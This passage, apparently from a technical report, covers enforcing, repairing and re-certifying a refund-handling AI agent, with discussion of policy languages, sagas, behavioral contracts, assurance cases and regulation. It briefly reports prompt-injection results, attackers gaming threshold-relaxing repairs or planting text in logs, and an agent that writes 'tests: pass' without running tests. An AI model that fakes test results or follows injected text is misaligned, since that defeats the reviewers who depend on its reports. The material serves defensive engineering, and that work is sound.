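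This fits easily into CI. The pipeline could let an equivalent rewrite through. If a change permits more than the old policy did, the pipeline could send it to the policy's owner with a sample request. The owner can judge "73 limited-edition units at a discount" much more easily than a logical formula.

AgentCore Policy uses the same policies before release and at runtime. When a team attaches policies to a gateway, the service analyses the whole set and rejects the set if it finds certain errors, such as a permission that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. At runtime, the gateway checks every tool call against the policies before forwarding it. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the policies would always deny.

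Cedar can still fail open because it ignores a policy that causes an error, for example by reading a field that the request doesn't contain (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). The customer loses a permission if the ignored policy was meant to permit something, but if it was meant to forbid something, another policy may permit the request. Cedar's validator catches most such errors beforehand by comparing each policy with a list of tools and their fields, which AgentCore generates from the tools' MCP descriptions.

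Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) also introduces formal verification for CEL, another policy language. It explains that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other requests.

### Rules that depend on history

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot express R1 by itself. In 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. For example, a Dogwood policy can permit a refund only if a manager approved one for the same order within the last hour. But Cedar's formal analysis does not cover these conditions, which is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language.

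AgentCore keeps the history that Dogwood needs separately for each session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. If a manager approves a refund in one session and the agent tries to pay it in the next, the new session contains no approval and the service blocks the refund, which is inconvenient but safe. However, the agent can exceed a cap on total refunds, because the total restarts from zero in each new session. The shop therefore has to enforce such a cap somewhere else, for example in its order database.

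Changing a Dogwood policy also ends all open sessions that depend on the history, because AWS doesn't want to judge old events by new rules. Any approval the agent hasn't used is lost, so managers may have to approve some refunds again after each policy release.

An organization that runs Cedar on its own servers can write code that maintains the counter of unused approvals from the section on formal checks and passes the current count with each request. The Cedar policy then only has to test whether the count is above zero, so the solver can still compare versions of the policy. A model checker can verify the code that updates the counter.

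### Harm through permitted actions

None of these methods stops an agent from doing harm with actions that the rules allow. For example, if a customer falsely claims that a parcel arrived broken and the agent refunds $150, the refund satisfies R1 and every policy in this section.

Xiao and colleagues measured a similar gap with prompt injection. They replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models and blocked any call whose target came from a tool's output, unless the user had named the target or the task legitimately involved it. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call, and the attack either distracted it from its task or appeared in its written reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using only legitimate values. The contracts took the list of legitimate targets from the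 benchmark's own task descriptions, whereas an organization deploying an agent would have to work out such a list for each request.

The shop could hold the agent's replies as well as its tool calls, and have a judge check each reply before the customer sees it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces such automated checks for harmful content and sensitive information in traffic through its gateway. But a false alarm does more damage when it blocks a reply than when it adds a conversation to a reviewer's list. Even the judge in the previous section's example, which wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable replies, would interrupt many good conversations. For R3, the shop may prefer to block a reply only when a fixed check finds a wrong amount or deadline, and have people review the judge's other flags afterwards.

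## How can a deployed agent be repaired after a violation?

A check that holds tool calls can still release a wrongful refund if it works from wrong information. The shop then has to make two repairs, neither of which accomplishes the other. It has to sort out the money, its records and its promises to the customer, and it has to change the agent system so that the same thing doesn't happen again.

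### One refund, paid twice

Take the earlier case in which the payment service pays an approved $300 refund but loses the connection, and the agent's second attempt pays it again. The agent then emails the customer that $300 is on its way. The trace shows only one successful refund, so the monitor for R1 reports nothing. The next morning, a program that compares the payment provider's statement with the order records finds a $300 discrepancy. The repair could go like this:

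1. Stop. The shop blocks the refund tool for all orders, because it doesn't yet know the cause. The agent can still answer questions.
2. Restore or compensate. The shop corrects its own order record, which it can simply overwrite. It also asks the customer to return the extra $300.
3. Resume. The shop can't just reload the agent's state from before the refund, because the agent would find an approved refund that it hasn't paid and would pay a third time. The reloaded state needs an up-to-date list of payments. Until step 6 succeeds, staff issue the refunds.
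4. Find the cause. The log shows a timeout, then a second request with a new request number. The wrapper had reported "no reply" as "not paid". The model acted sensibly on false information, so a new line in the prompt would be the wrong fix.
5. Change the system. The wrapper now sends the same request number with every retry, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat. It also reports a missing reply as "unknown".
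6. Recheck the change. A model checker runs the wrapper against a stand-in for the payment service that may pay, refuse or time out. The shop confirms that the real service ignores repeated numbers, as the stand-in does. It also reruns its test conversations, because the agent has never had to deal with the result "unknown".
7. Add a permanent test. CI now includes a conversation in which the service pays and then drops the connection. The shop confirms that the old wrapper fails this test.

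Getting the money back doesn't undo the violation of R1. To monitor repairs, the shop needs another rule, such as one requiring it to recover or write off every wrongful payment within five working days.

The sequence depends on preparations that the shop has to make before anything goes wrong:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Complete logs, with request numbers, timeouts and component versions | The shop can't tell a failed payment from one whose reply got lost |
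| Saved states of the agent and the order | The agent starts again from nothing and may repeat earlier actions |
| Tools that the shop can reverse or compensate for | Somebody has to invent a correction during the incident |
| A limit on repair attempts | A failing repair repeats its own side effects, such as charging a card five times |
| A person for irreversible cases | The agent picks a remedy that nobody has authorised |

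### Why a sent email cannot be rolled back

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, cites a definition from classical planning under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Marking an order as "returned" is reversible, but a refund is only partly reversible because the customer may already have spent the money, and even if they send it back, both transfers stay on the bank statement.

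Databases have a similar problem with long tasks. An ordinary database transaction takes effect completely or not at all, and other users normally don't see it half finished. This often requires locking the affected records, which is impractical for a task that takes days. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long task into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs them with compensating transactions C₁, C₂, and so on. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

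A product return could be a saga of four steps:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T₁: Put the item back in stock | Remove it from stock |
| T₂: Cancel the loyalty points from the purchase | Restore the points |
| T₃: Pay the refund | Ask for the money back |
| T₄: Email the customer | Send a correction |

Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can act on its result before the compensation runs. If another customer has already bought the returned item, C₁ can't simply remove it from stock.

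The email is the hardest step to undo because a copy is on a server that the shop doesn't control, and the customer may have read it and made plans. Sending a correction doesn't remove the original. The shop can reduce the problem by sending the email last, once it knows what the payment service did.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, notes that outside effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. It recommends linking every such effect to the records that justified it. If the shop learns that someone entered an approval by mistake, it can then list which refunds relied on it. Few systems are ready for this, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism.

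Someone also has to choose a compensating action for each tool. *SagaLLM* (2025) uses language models to generate these actions, and saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning for use in later corrections. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that a model can pick the wrong compensating tool or give it the wrong inputs, and that retries make mistakes more likely by cluttering the model's context. A team with a dozen tools can avoid these problems by writing the compensating actions by hand.

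*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes compensation part of the permission policy. A rule that allows an action with side effects must also name its compensation, and permission for the action includes permission to compensate if the rule's condition later becomes false. The proposal leaves open what to do when several agents act at once. For example, one agent might charge the customer's card for the extra $300 while another deducts $300 from the customer's next refund. The shop would then take back $600, so it should handle corrections to an order one at a time.

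### Contracts with recovery terms

An agent can repair some violations with a better next reply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) divides rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. The contract lists corrective actions for soft rules, such as asking the model to rewrite a rude reply. It lists none for hard rules, so it would record a wrongful refund but not repair it.

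Let S(t) be the share of soft rules that hold at step t. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if

P(every hard rule holds at every step) ≥ p
P(whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps) ≥ p.

Suppose the shop has ten soft rules and chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. At least 95% of sessions must have no hard violation. In at least 95% of sessions, whenever two or more soft rules are broken at once, the number broken must fall to one or none within three steps. An agent can break one soft rule at every step of every session and still meet the definition, because S never falls below 0.9. If the shop cares about each rule separately, it should set δ to zero.

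To show the value of recovery, Bhardwaj considers an agent that complies at each step with probability q = 0.99, independently of the other steps. The chance of 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose that recovery succeeds after r = 95% of violations. Each step leaves an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.0005, so the chance that all violations in 100 steps get repaired is at least

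1 − 100 × 0.0005 = 95%.

The two percentages measure different things. About 63% of sessions contain a violation with or without recovery. That rate may be acceptable when the violation is a rude reply, but not when it loses money.

Bhardwaj also models gradual drift. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of broken rules with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference. It changes according to

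dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which behaviour drifts without correction, γ is the strength of recovery, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. On average, D stops changing when α = γD, so it settles at α/γ. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1 per turn, that level is 0.10. An agent that starts at zero reaches about 0.07 after 12 turns. Doubling γ halves the final level to 0.05. The chance that a settled agent exceeds its average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²), which for η = 0.05 and σ = 0.01 is about 8%.

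The condition stressed in the paper, γ > α, guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, the worst possible score. An agent with α = 0.20 and γ = 0.25 meets the condition, yet its average drift settles at 0.80.

### What the experiments show

Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers in 1,980 sessions. With a contract, the models complied with 97.3% of hard rules on average, compared with 96.1% without one. Only Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved significantly. The contract also put the rules into the prompt, so the improvement may have come from the prompt alone rather than from monitoring or recovery.

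In 12-turn sessions, asking the model for a corrected reply worked every time with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time with Llama 3.3 70B, and 17% of the time with Mistral Large 3. A team that switches models may therefore have to redesign how its agent recovers. By default, Bhardwaj's software only reports soft violations, so the team has to supply the correction.

In a further experiment with recovery switched off, soft violations, compliance scores and drift stayed the same for all four models tested. GPT-5.2, for example, had 6.07 soft violations per session with or without recovery. Only an overall reliability index fell, from 0.949 to 0.741 for GPT-5.2, and that index includes successful recovery as a component. The paper describes scoring the corrected reply in one place and the original reply in another, so it is unclear from this experiment whether recovery improved the agents'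 behaviour.

The drift measurements don't fit the theory well either. In theory, an agent that starts below its final level should drift quickly at first and then level off. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then rose to 0.17 by the twelfth. The scores stayed below the alarm threshold, but 12 turns are too few to show that they would have stopped rising.

The first paper also combined contracts across several agents by multiplying their success rates. Five agents at 95% each, with four handovers at 98%, give about 71%. This assumes that if a handover goes well, the next agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the earlier agents. The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested that assumption by running two copies of one small Mistral model in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. The first copy failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed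 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

The old calculation, which multiplies the two agents' individual rates, is too pessimistic when both agents must succeed, because shared failures leave more tasks on which neither fails. It is too optimistic when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, so having a second copy of a model review the first copy's repairs gives much less protection than calculated. Part of the overlap may come from the first agent passing its mistakes to the second, but strong overlap also appeared between agents that never saw each other's work. When the second agent was a model from another company, both agents still failed on 79% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, compared with 90% for two copies of the same model.

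The sequel replaces multiplication with a guarantee based on how often agents succeed together. In tests with four agents, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. The guaranteed rate was only 25% using data on single agents and pairs, and rose to 41% with data on groups of three. The guarantee applies only to the model versions tested, so a repair that replaces a model requires new measurements. The sequel did not measure α or γ, so the drift bound remains largely theoretical.

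### Can an attacker exploit the repair?

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) argues that an automatic intervention should only restrict what an agent may do. If the system can also relax its thresholds, an attacker can trigger that change. Suppose the shop's repair program raises the $200 limit whenever managers approve nearly every refund above it. An attacker with many accounts could make honest $210 claims until the limit rises to $300, and then make false claims for $290 that no manager sees.

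The objection is about thresholds, but other kinds of recovery have related weaknesses:

- Asking the model for a new reply relaxes no threshold, but it gives an attacker more attempts. If a judge independently misses 20% of bad replies, one attempt gets past it 20% of the time and three attempts 49% of the time. A limit on retries reduces this risk.
- Compensation can pay out money. If a customer's claim that a refund never arrived triggers a new payment, dishonest customers will make that claim. The correction should pass the same permission check as any refund and rely on the payment provider's records.
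- Loading a saved state can relax a limit by accident, because it may bring back an approval that the agent has already used. The shop should keep approvals and refund totals outside the saved state.
- A change to the code or the permission policy can allow more than before. For policies written in Cedar, the solver comparison described in the section on enforcement can detect this before release.

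A rule that allows only restrictions also has a drawback. Marín and Chaudhary's automatic controller can keep its thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent, so it can't reverse its own false alarm. They describe how this can harm groups about whom a system has little data. Strict thresholds block more of their requests, the system counts the blocked requests as further anomalies, and the anomalies seem to justify the strict thresholds. An attacker who can trigger alarms could also shut down refunds for everybody. Someone at the shop therefore needs the authority to loosen a threshold after looking at the evidence. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet evaluated their system experimentally.

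### Letting a model change the system

A language model can also propose the lasting fix. *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a repair loop for programs that run several activities at once. A language model first turns a written requirement into a simplified model of the program that names every shared resource and numbers every statement. A checker applies 61 rules to this model and fixes mechanical mistakes itself. Another program then translates the model into a Petri net, a diagram of how parallel activities can proceed, and searches every state that the net can reach. If it finds a fault, it reports the responsible statements to the language model, which revises them. By default, the loop stops after five unsuccessful rounds.

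In Zhang and Liu's example, one activity waits for a signal from another. If the signal arrives before the first activity starts waiting, the signal is lost and that activity waits forever. A repair could prevent lost signals by deleting every signal, but then the waiting activity could never finish. The loop therefore also checks that the user's stated goals are still reachable, in this case that the waiting activity can finish, and rejects any repair that fails this check.

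The shop needs the same kind of check, because a repair that blocks every refund satisfies R1. The goal could be that a customer with an approved return receives the money. But reachability requires only that some run reaches that goal, so a repair that allows refunds only on Tuesdays would pass. The shop therefore also needs tests of ordinary cases. Zhang and Liu tried the method on nine typical patterns of parallel activity. The method verifies the simplified model and doesn't prove that the source code matches it.

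The shop can't check every possible conversation after changing a prompt, so it has to test the change statistically. Automatic repair makes this harder because each new candidate is another chance for a bad prompt to pass. Suppose the pipeline passes a bad version 10% of the time, as in the earlier example of a sequential test. If a repair agent submits five bad prompts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The shop should limit the number of candidates and test the selected prompt on conversations that the repair agent has never seen.

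The recheck also has to cover recovery. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj argues that passing repeated tests can certify that an agent satisfies its contract. But the argument redefines k, the number of steps the original contract allows for recovery, as a number of consecutive observations. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that the agent recovers in time. The shop can test this by provoking soft violations and counting the steps until the agent complies again.

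### How much authority repair agents have

Repair agents already work in CI, mostly on ordinary software. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) reviews research prototypes and commercial products, including tools from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. These agents read a failure, write a patch and rerun the tests, but a person usually decides whether to merge it. None of the systems could change a deployment policy, an approval gate or a rollback threshold without human approval. The review was not systematic and relied partly on vendors' documentation, so it may have missed exceptions.

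Barnes and colleagues found that safety in these systems comes from the approval process around the agent. None of the systems formally verifies the agent's behaviour. Barnes and colleagues warn that a team may extend an agent's authority in small steps, each of which seems reasonable, until people no longer control releases. They also warn that an attacker could steer the repair by planting text in a log or error message. In the double-refund case, the repair agent would read logs that may contain customers' messages, so the shop should treat the agent's patch as untrusted even if the agent is reliable.

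The evidence for the seven steps is uneven:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Stop | Working systems block agents' tool calls |
| Restore or compensate | Researchers have built agents that undo actions, but *Always-On Agents* found no test of undoing a tool's effects after the agent's permission had lapsed |
| Resume | Models can correct a reply and carry on, with success rates from 17% to 100% in Bhardwaj's longer sessions |
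| Find the cause and change the system | Agents do this for failed software builds, usually with human approval before merging |
| Recheck the change | Routine for code, while the goal check in *CIR+CVN* has been tried on nine small models |
| Add a permanent test | Ordinary engineering practice, which none of these studies measured for violations by deployed agents |

AIR, a language for handling incidents in agents, comes closest to a test of the whole sequence. According to Bhardwaj, it covers detection, containment, recovery and removal of the cause, and succeeds more than 90% of the time. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, goes furthest in undoing actions. According to *POLAR*, an undo agent records everything the system has done on a stack, and a severity score determines whether a batch of changes is kept or reversed. That works for a server setting, which the agent can restore,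 but reversing the shop's duplicate refund still depends on the customer returning $300.

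## What does software assurance require when an approved system changes?

After the double refund, the shop changed its payment wrapper. Before it turns the refund tool back on, someone has to decide whether the agent is still acceptable. The shop has proofs, test results and monitor records from before the repair, but some of them no longer describe the current system. To find out which ones are still valid, the shop needs to know what each one supported, which is recorded in an assurance case.

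### An assurance case for R1

An assurance case has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system in a particular use. The evidence consists of results that others can inspect, such as a proof or a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted.

For the refund agent, the claim could be that no customer receives a refund above $200 without an unused approval for that order. The argument has four steps, shown here with invented figures:

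| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The counter never permits more large refunds than managers have approved | Code proof: the model checker's result for the approval counter | One database transaction reads and reduces the counter |
| The policy refuses a large refund when the counter is at zero | Policy analysis: the solver finds no such request that the policy permits | The gateway passes on the true amount and count |
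| The wrapper pays each permitted refund at most once | Test results: 50 dropped connections, each followed by a retry, and no double payment | The payment service continues to recognise repeated request numbers |
| No payment bypasses the gateway | Monitor records: the provider's statement matches the approvals for the last 3,000 large refunds | Only the gateway has the payment password |

If all four steps hold, every large refund that reaches a customer has its own approval.

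The monitor records would be weak evidence on their own, even though they concern real money. By the 3/n rule from the section on testing, 3,000 large refunds without a mismatch still allow a violation rate as high as 1 in 1,000. The records are more useful for checking the assumptions, and the provider's statement revealed the duplicate $300 refund.

No row depends on the language model, so the shop can replace the model without reopening the case for R1. A case for R3, the rule against contradicting the refund policy, would rest mostly on test conversations and a judge's verdicts, and a new model would undermine nearly all of that evidence.

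### When evidence expires

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes that the CI pipeline should maintain the case. Each piece of evidence becomes a record that names the property, the measure, the result and the test conditions. It also contains a hash of the tested file, which shows whether the file has changed since the test. Links between records show which depend on which. When a component changes, the pipeline follows the links from that component and rechecks only what it reaches. A new payment wrapper would require rechecking the third step of the shop's case, but not the counter's proof.

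Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that answers questions from a set of documents. The team merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the pipeline records the weighted average, 92%. That figure is correct for the documents, but the answers may be less accurate if most users ask about the new material. Later, a monitor finds errors in 5% of sampled answers, up from 2%. The limit is 4%, so the pipeline restores the previous version. Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had started asking about topics the documents cover poorly. The pipeline can detect that evidence has expired, but someone still has to find the cause. In this case, restoring the previous version might not help, because it would face the same questions.

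Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, lists nine things on which evidence can depend: source code, requirements, policy, environment, tools, model, dataset, hardware and authority. After a change, an assessment labels each dependency as unchanged, in need of revalidation, stale or unknown. A team may reuse evidence only if all of that evidence's dependencies are listed and unchanged, so an incomplete list leads to more checking.

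Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test can't show that a manager had authority to approve a refund, and a list of components can't show that the system meets a requirement. A passing result doesn't cancel a failing one for the same claim. Just before a release, the pipeline checks again that the files are the approved ones. Koch has programmed these rules and tested them on prepared cases, but has not measured whether they reduce faults in production.

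*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a simpler rule. Each certificate covers one exact combination of code, model version and ontology (the formal description of an industry's rules used to derive the tests). Changing any of the three voids the whole certificate. The rule is hard to misapply, but the shop would have to repeat every test after a one-line bug fix, which gives the team a reason to postpone small fixes.

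The shop can draw up its own list of what each change affects:

| Change | Evidence lost | Checks to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pass rates on test conversations, recovery rates, drift baselines and the judge's measured error rates on this agent's replies | Test conversations, recovery tests and a newly labelled sample of sessions. Restart the counts behind any failure estimates |
| Prompt | The same, since an edit can affect behaviour it doesn't mention | The full set of test conversations, including those on unrelated topics |
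| Tool | The match between the tool and its stand-in, the translation of tool calls into events, and possibly the wrapper's proof | Tests of the stand-in against the real tool, the wrapper's proof, one rule-breaking trace per rule, the policy's validation, and conversations that use the tool |
| Permission policy | The solver's result, and tests of how the agent responds to a refusal | Comparison of the old and new policies, the solver's check for R1, and tests that legitimate refunds still go through |
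| Data source | Retrieval tests and, if the refund policy changed, all grades for R3 | Access and freshness checks, sample questions, and new labels under the new policy |
| Monitor or judge | Its false-alarm and miss rates, its response times, and comparisons with earlier records | Stored traces with known violations, labelled sessions, and a test that refunds stop when the monitor fails |
| None that anyone knows of | Confidence that the live system is still the one the team tested | Scheduled checks |

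If a prompt edit and a tool update arrive in the same week, the team has to run the test conversations with both changes in place. It also shouldn't adjust the acceptance criteria to suit the result. In Koch's scheme, the criteria stay fixed during verification, and any proposal to change them waits until the next round.

### Changes that arrive without notice

Fixing versions reduces unexpected changes. The shop can pin the model to a dated version, install a particular release of each tool server, keep its own copy of the refund policy, and list them all in a release manifest like Song's. But a provider can retire a pinned model, and the servers that run it can develop faults, as those running Claude did in 2025.

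Scheduled checks cover part of this gap. Some need only one run, such as an hourly script that calls each tool in a test account, compares the returned fields with the expected ones and confirms that the hash of the policy document hasn't changed. Detecting changes in the model's behaviour requires repeated runs. The earlier test for a drop from 95% to 85% takes 77 runs, so a daily test at 15 cents a run costs about $12.

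A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 18 false alarms a year. If the shop repeats the test after each alarm and acts only when both tests fail, it can expect to act on about one false alarm a year. Each test detects a real drop to 85% about 90% of the time, so both would detect it on the first day about 81% of the time. They would usually miss a drop of one or two points.

### The July 2026 framework

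Many teams that build agents have nobody who could maintain such a table. Levy and Berger designed their framework for office staff who create agents but have no engineering training. Someone registers the agent by recording its owner, purpose, importance and a few examples of good results. The framework builds two documents from this information.

The dependency map lists what the agent needs to work, including models, prompts, tools, files, permissions and schedules, as well as the people or programs that use its output. The readiness contract states the minimum conditions for using the agent. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, it has five:

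1. The agent can reach its documents and search index.
2. Sample questions retrieve current and relevant material.
3. The tools run and return the expected fields.
4. The output has the required structure.
5. The agent has a valid owner and someone to whom problems can go next.

Checks of these conditions run on a schedule and after known changes. A failed check produces a record of the failure's probable class, its severity and a suggested remedy. For a minor agent, the record may go only to the owner. For an agent in regular operational use, an administrator should also receive the record, and the organisation may restrict the agent until it passes again.

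An agent can work perfectly and still fail the fifth condition. If the agent's owner moves to another department, nobody will read the next alarm. Levy and Berger therefore treat a missing owner as a fault in its own right.

Levy and Berger tried the framework on six scenarios of their own, using a custom version of ChatGPT as the auditor. Four contained a confirmed fault, such as a missing document or an agent without an owner, and the auditor declared those agents not ready. In the other two, the evidence was insufficient, and the auditor reported the relevant property as unknown or impossible to verify from outside. All six results matched the findings they had written down beforehand. The paper reports no test on the aerospace company's agent that prompted the work, and it does not measure how often the auditor would miss faults or raise false alarms.

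The auditor also needs an outside scheduler to run continuously. Because it is a language-model agent, it can drift like the agents it checks. Levy and Berger do not aim to prove full semantic correctness, so a pass means only that the agent's sources, tools and sample outputs looked right at the last check. For the refund agent, such a contract could reveal an outdated policy document but would not show that every reply agrees with the policy.

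### Proofs in aviation and signed builds

Aviation authorities already accept proofs as evidence. Developers of airborne software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for five levels of software according to how much harm a failure could do. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must use a notation with a precise meaning, justify the claim that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and state and justify every assumption. They must still run tests on the target computer, because a proof about a program doesn't cover the hardware.

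When a developer modifies approved software, DO-178C calls for analyzing what the change affects and verifying those parts again. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C and DO-333 as one way to meet its binding airworthiness rules, so a manufacturer may propose another.

To meet these criteria, the shop would have to supplement its proof about the approval counter by justifying the database assumption and testing the compiled program on a real server. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* notes that no comparable standard exists for business agents.

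A proof about the wrapper is also of little use if the live server runs a different build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies a record of how software was built, which the build service can sign. According to Koch, the record identifies the finished file, the build service, its settings and the software's dependencies. A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a list of the steps and who may perform each one, and whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If somebody alters the wrapper between verification and packaging, the hashes don't match and the deployment server can refuse it.

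Both specifications are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them. A valid signature shows where a file came from, but the file can still contain bugs. With a hosted language model, the shop has no file to hash, so its record can contain only the version that the provider reports. Koch describes a tool that lists AI components and marks each detail as declared, inferred or unresolved, so the shop can at least see how much it is accepting without verification.

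### Planned changes to medical devices

Developers can also agree on future changes with a regulator before making them, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

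The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the December 2024 edition is labelled as such on its first page. But the law still requires authorisation for a device, and a change outside the plan may require a new submission.

The shop could write a similar plan for its agent. The planned change might be a move to a newer version of the same model. The method would specify the test conversations, the number of runs and the pass mark, and the expected effects would include new baselines for the monitors. The shop's managers would approve the plan once, and later model updates that meet its conditions could go live without another meeting. A new tool would fall outside the plan. Setting the pass mark before seeing any results also makes it harder for the team to excuse a disappointing test.

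### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the organisations that develop such systems and put them on the market, to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also write a monitoring plan.

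The dates changed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July. It postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

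Article 72 is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. The monitoring duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before those dates.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use it.

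The Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or any change to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance are not substantial modifications, much as with the FDA's plans.

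Systems placed on the market before the new dates are subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article doesn't specify whether replacing a language model is a significant change. This could give a provider a reason not to update an old system, even when doing so would make it safer.

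The provision on suppliers may be the most useful one for changes made without notice. A company that supplies a model or tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendment adds fines for breaking this rule. The rule does not explicitly require notice of every model update, so the provider should ask for it in the agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models.

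An agent that only issues refunds for an online shop is probably not a high-risk system, but it would probably become one if it also judged customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments.

| | Status | What to do after a change |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | A standard that authorities accept as one way to meet binding rules | Analyse what the change affects and verify it again |
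| SLSA and in-toto | Voluntary, unless a contract or another rule requires them | Produce new signed records for the new build |
| FDA change control plan | Nonbinding guidance on writing the plan, within a binding authorisation system | Follow the authorised plan, or check whether the change needs a new submission |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Continue monitoring, and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
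| Commission's guidance on monitoring plans | Guidance, due by 2 September 2027 | Use it to update the monitoring plan |

### When approval becomes a ritual

All these arrangements end with a person or organisation accepting the evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this acceptance can become a formality. In their view, responsibility for a decision requires both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. A reviewer who approves changes from AI agents keeps the authority but can lose the capacity, because the agents produce more changes than the reviewer can understand.

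Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs 30 minutes to understand each change, which is enough time for 12 changes. If the agents propose 60, the reviewer has six minutes for each and will tend to approve a change after seeing only that the CI checks passed. The records don't distinguish this approval from a careful one. After an accident, the reviewer points to the CI results, but these may rest on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a check that looks for "tests: pass" in the agent's output, which the agent can write without running a test.

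They argue that adding more checks makes this worse. A list of passed checks is quicker to read than code, so a busy reviewer spends even less time on the code. As reviewers read less code, they also lose the habits and knowledge they need to understand a change, and their capacity to review falls further. Better tools or training can delay the breakdown of review but can't prevent it as long as one person has to approve every change.

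The paper bases its conclusion on its assumptions, without measurements or an estimate of where the breaking point lies. Still, something similar contributed to the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and user ratings than to expert testers' doubts.

The strength of the objection depends on what the checks establish. A reviewer learns more about R1 from a passing proof of the approval counter than from half an hour of reading, provided somebody has checked the short specification. Automated evidence can therefore reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Suppose 55 of the 60 changes leave the specifications, prompts and permission policy alone and pass checks that cover everything the shop cares about in that code. The shop could merge those without a signature. Reviewing the other five would take two and a half hours, well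 within the reviewer's day.

This is close to one of Romanchuk and Bondar's three options, making someone responsible for a batch of changes or a whole system instead of each decision. The other two are to limit the number of changes, or to let the system act on its own and make the organisation liable for the results. All three have drawbacks. A system owner accepts the risk of changes that nobody has read, so this is reasonable only where the checks are strong. For prompts and for R3, where a pass means a sample of conversations went well, a person should still read some of the traces.

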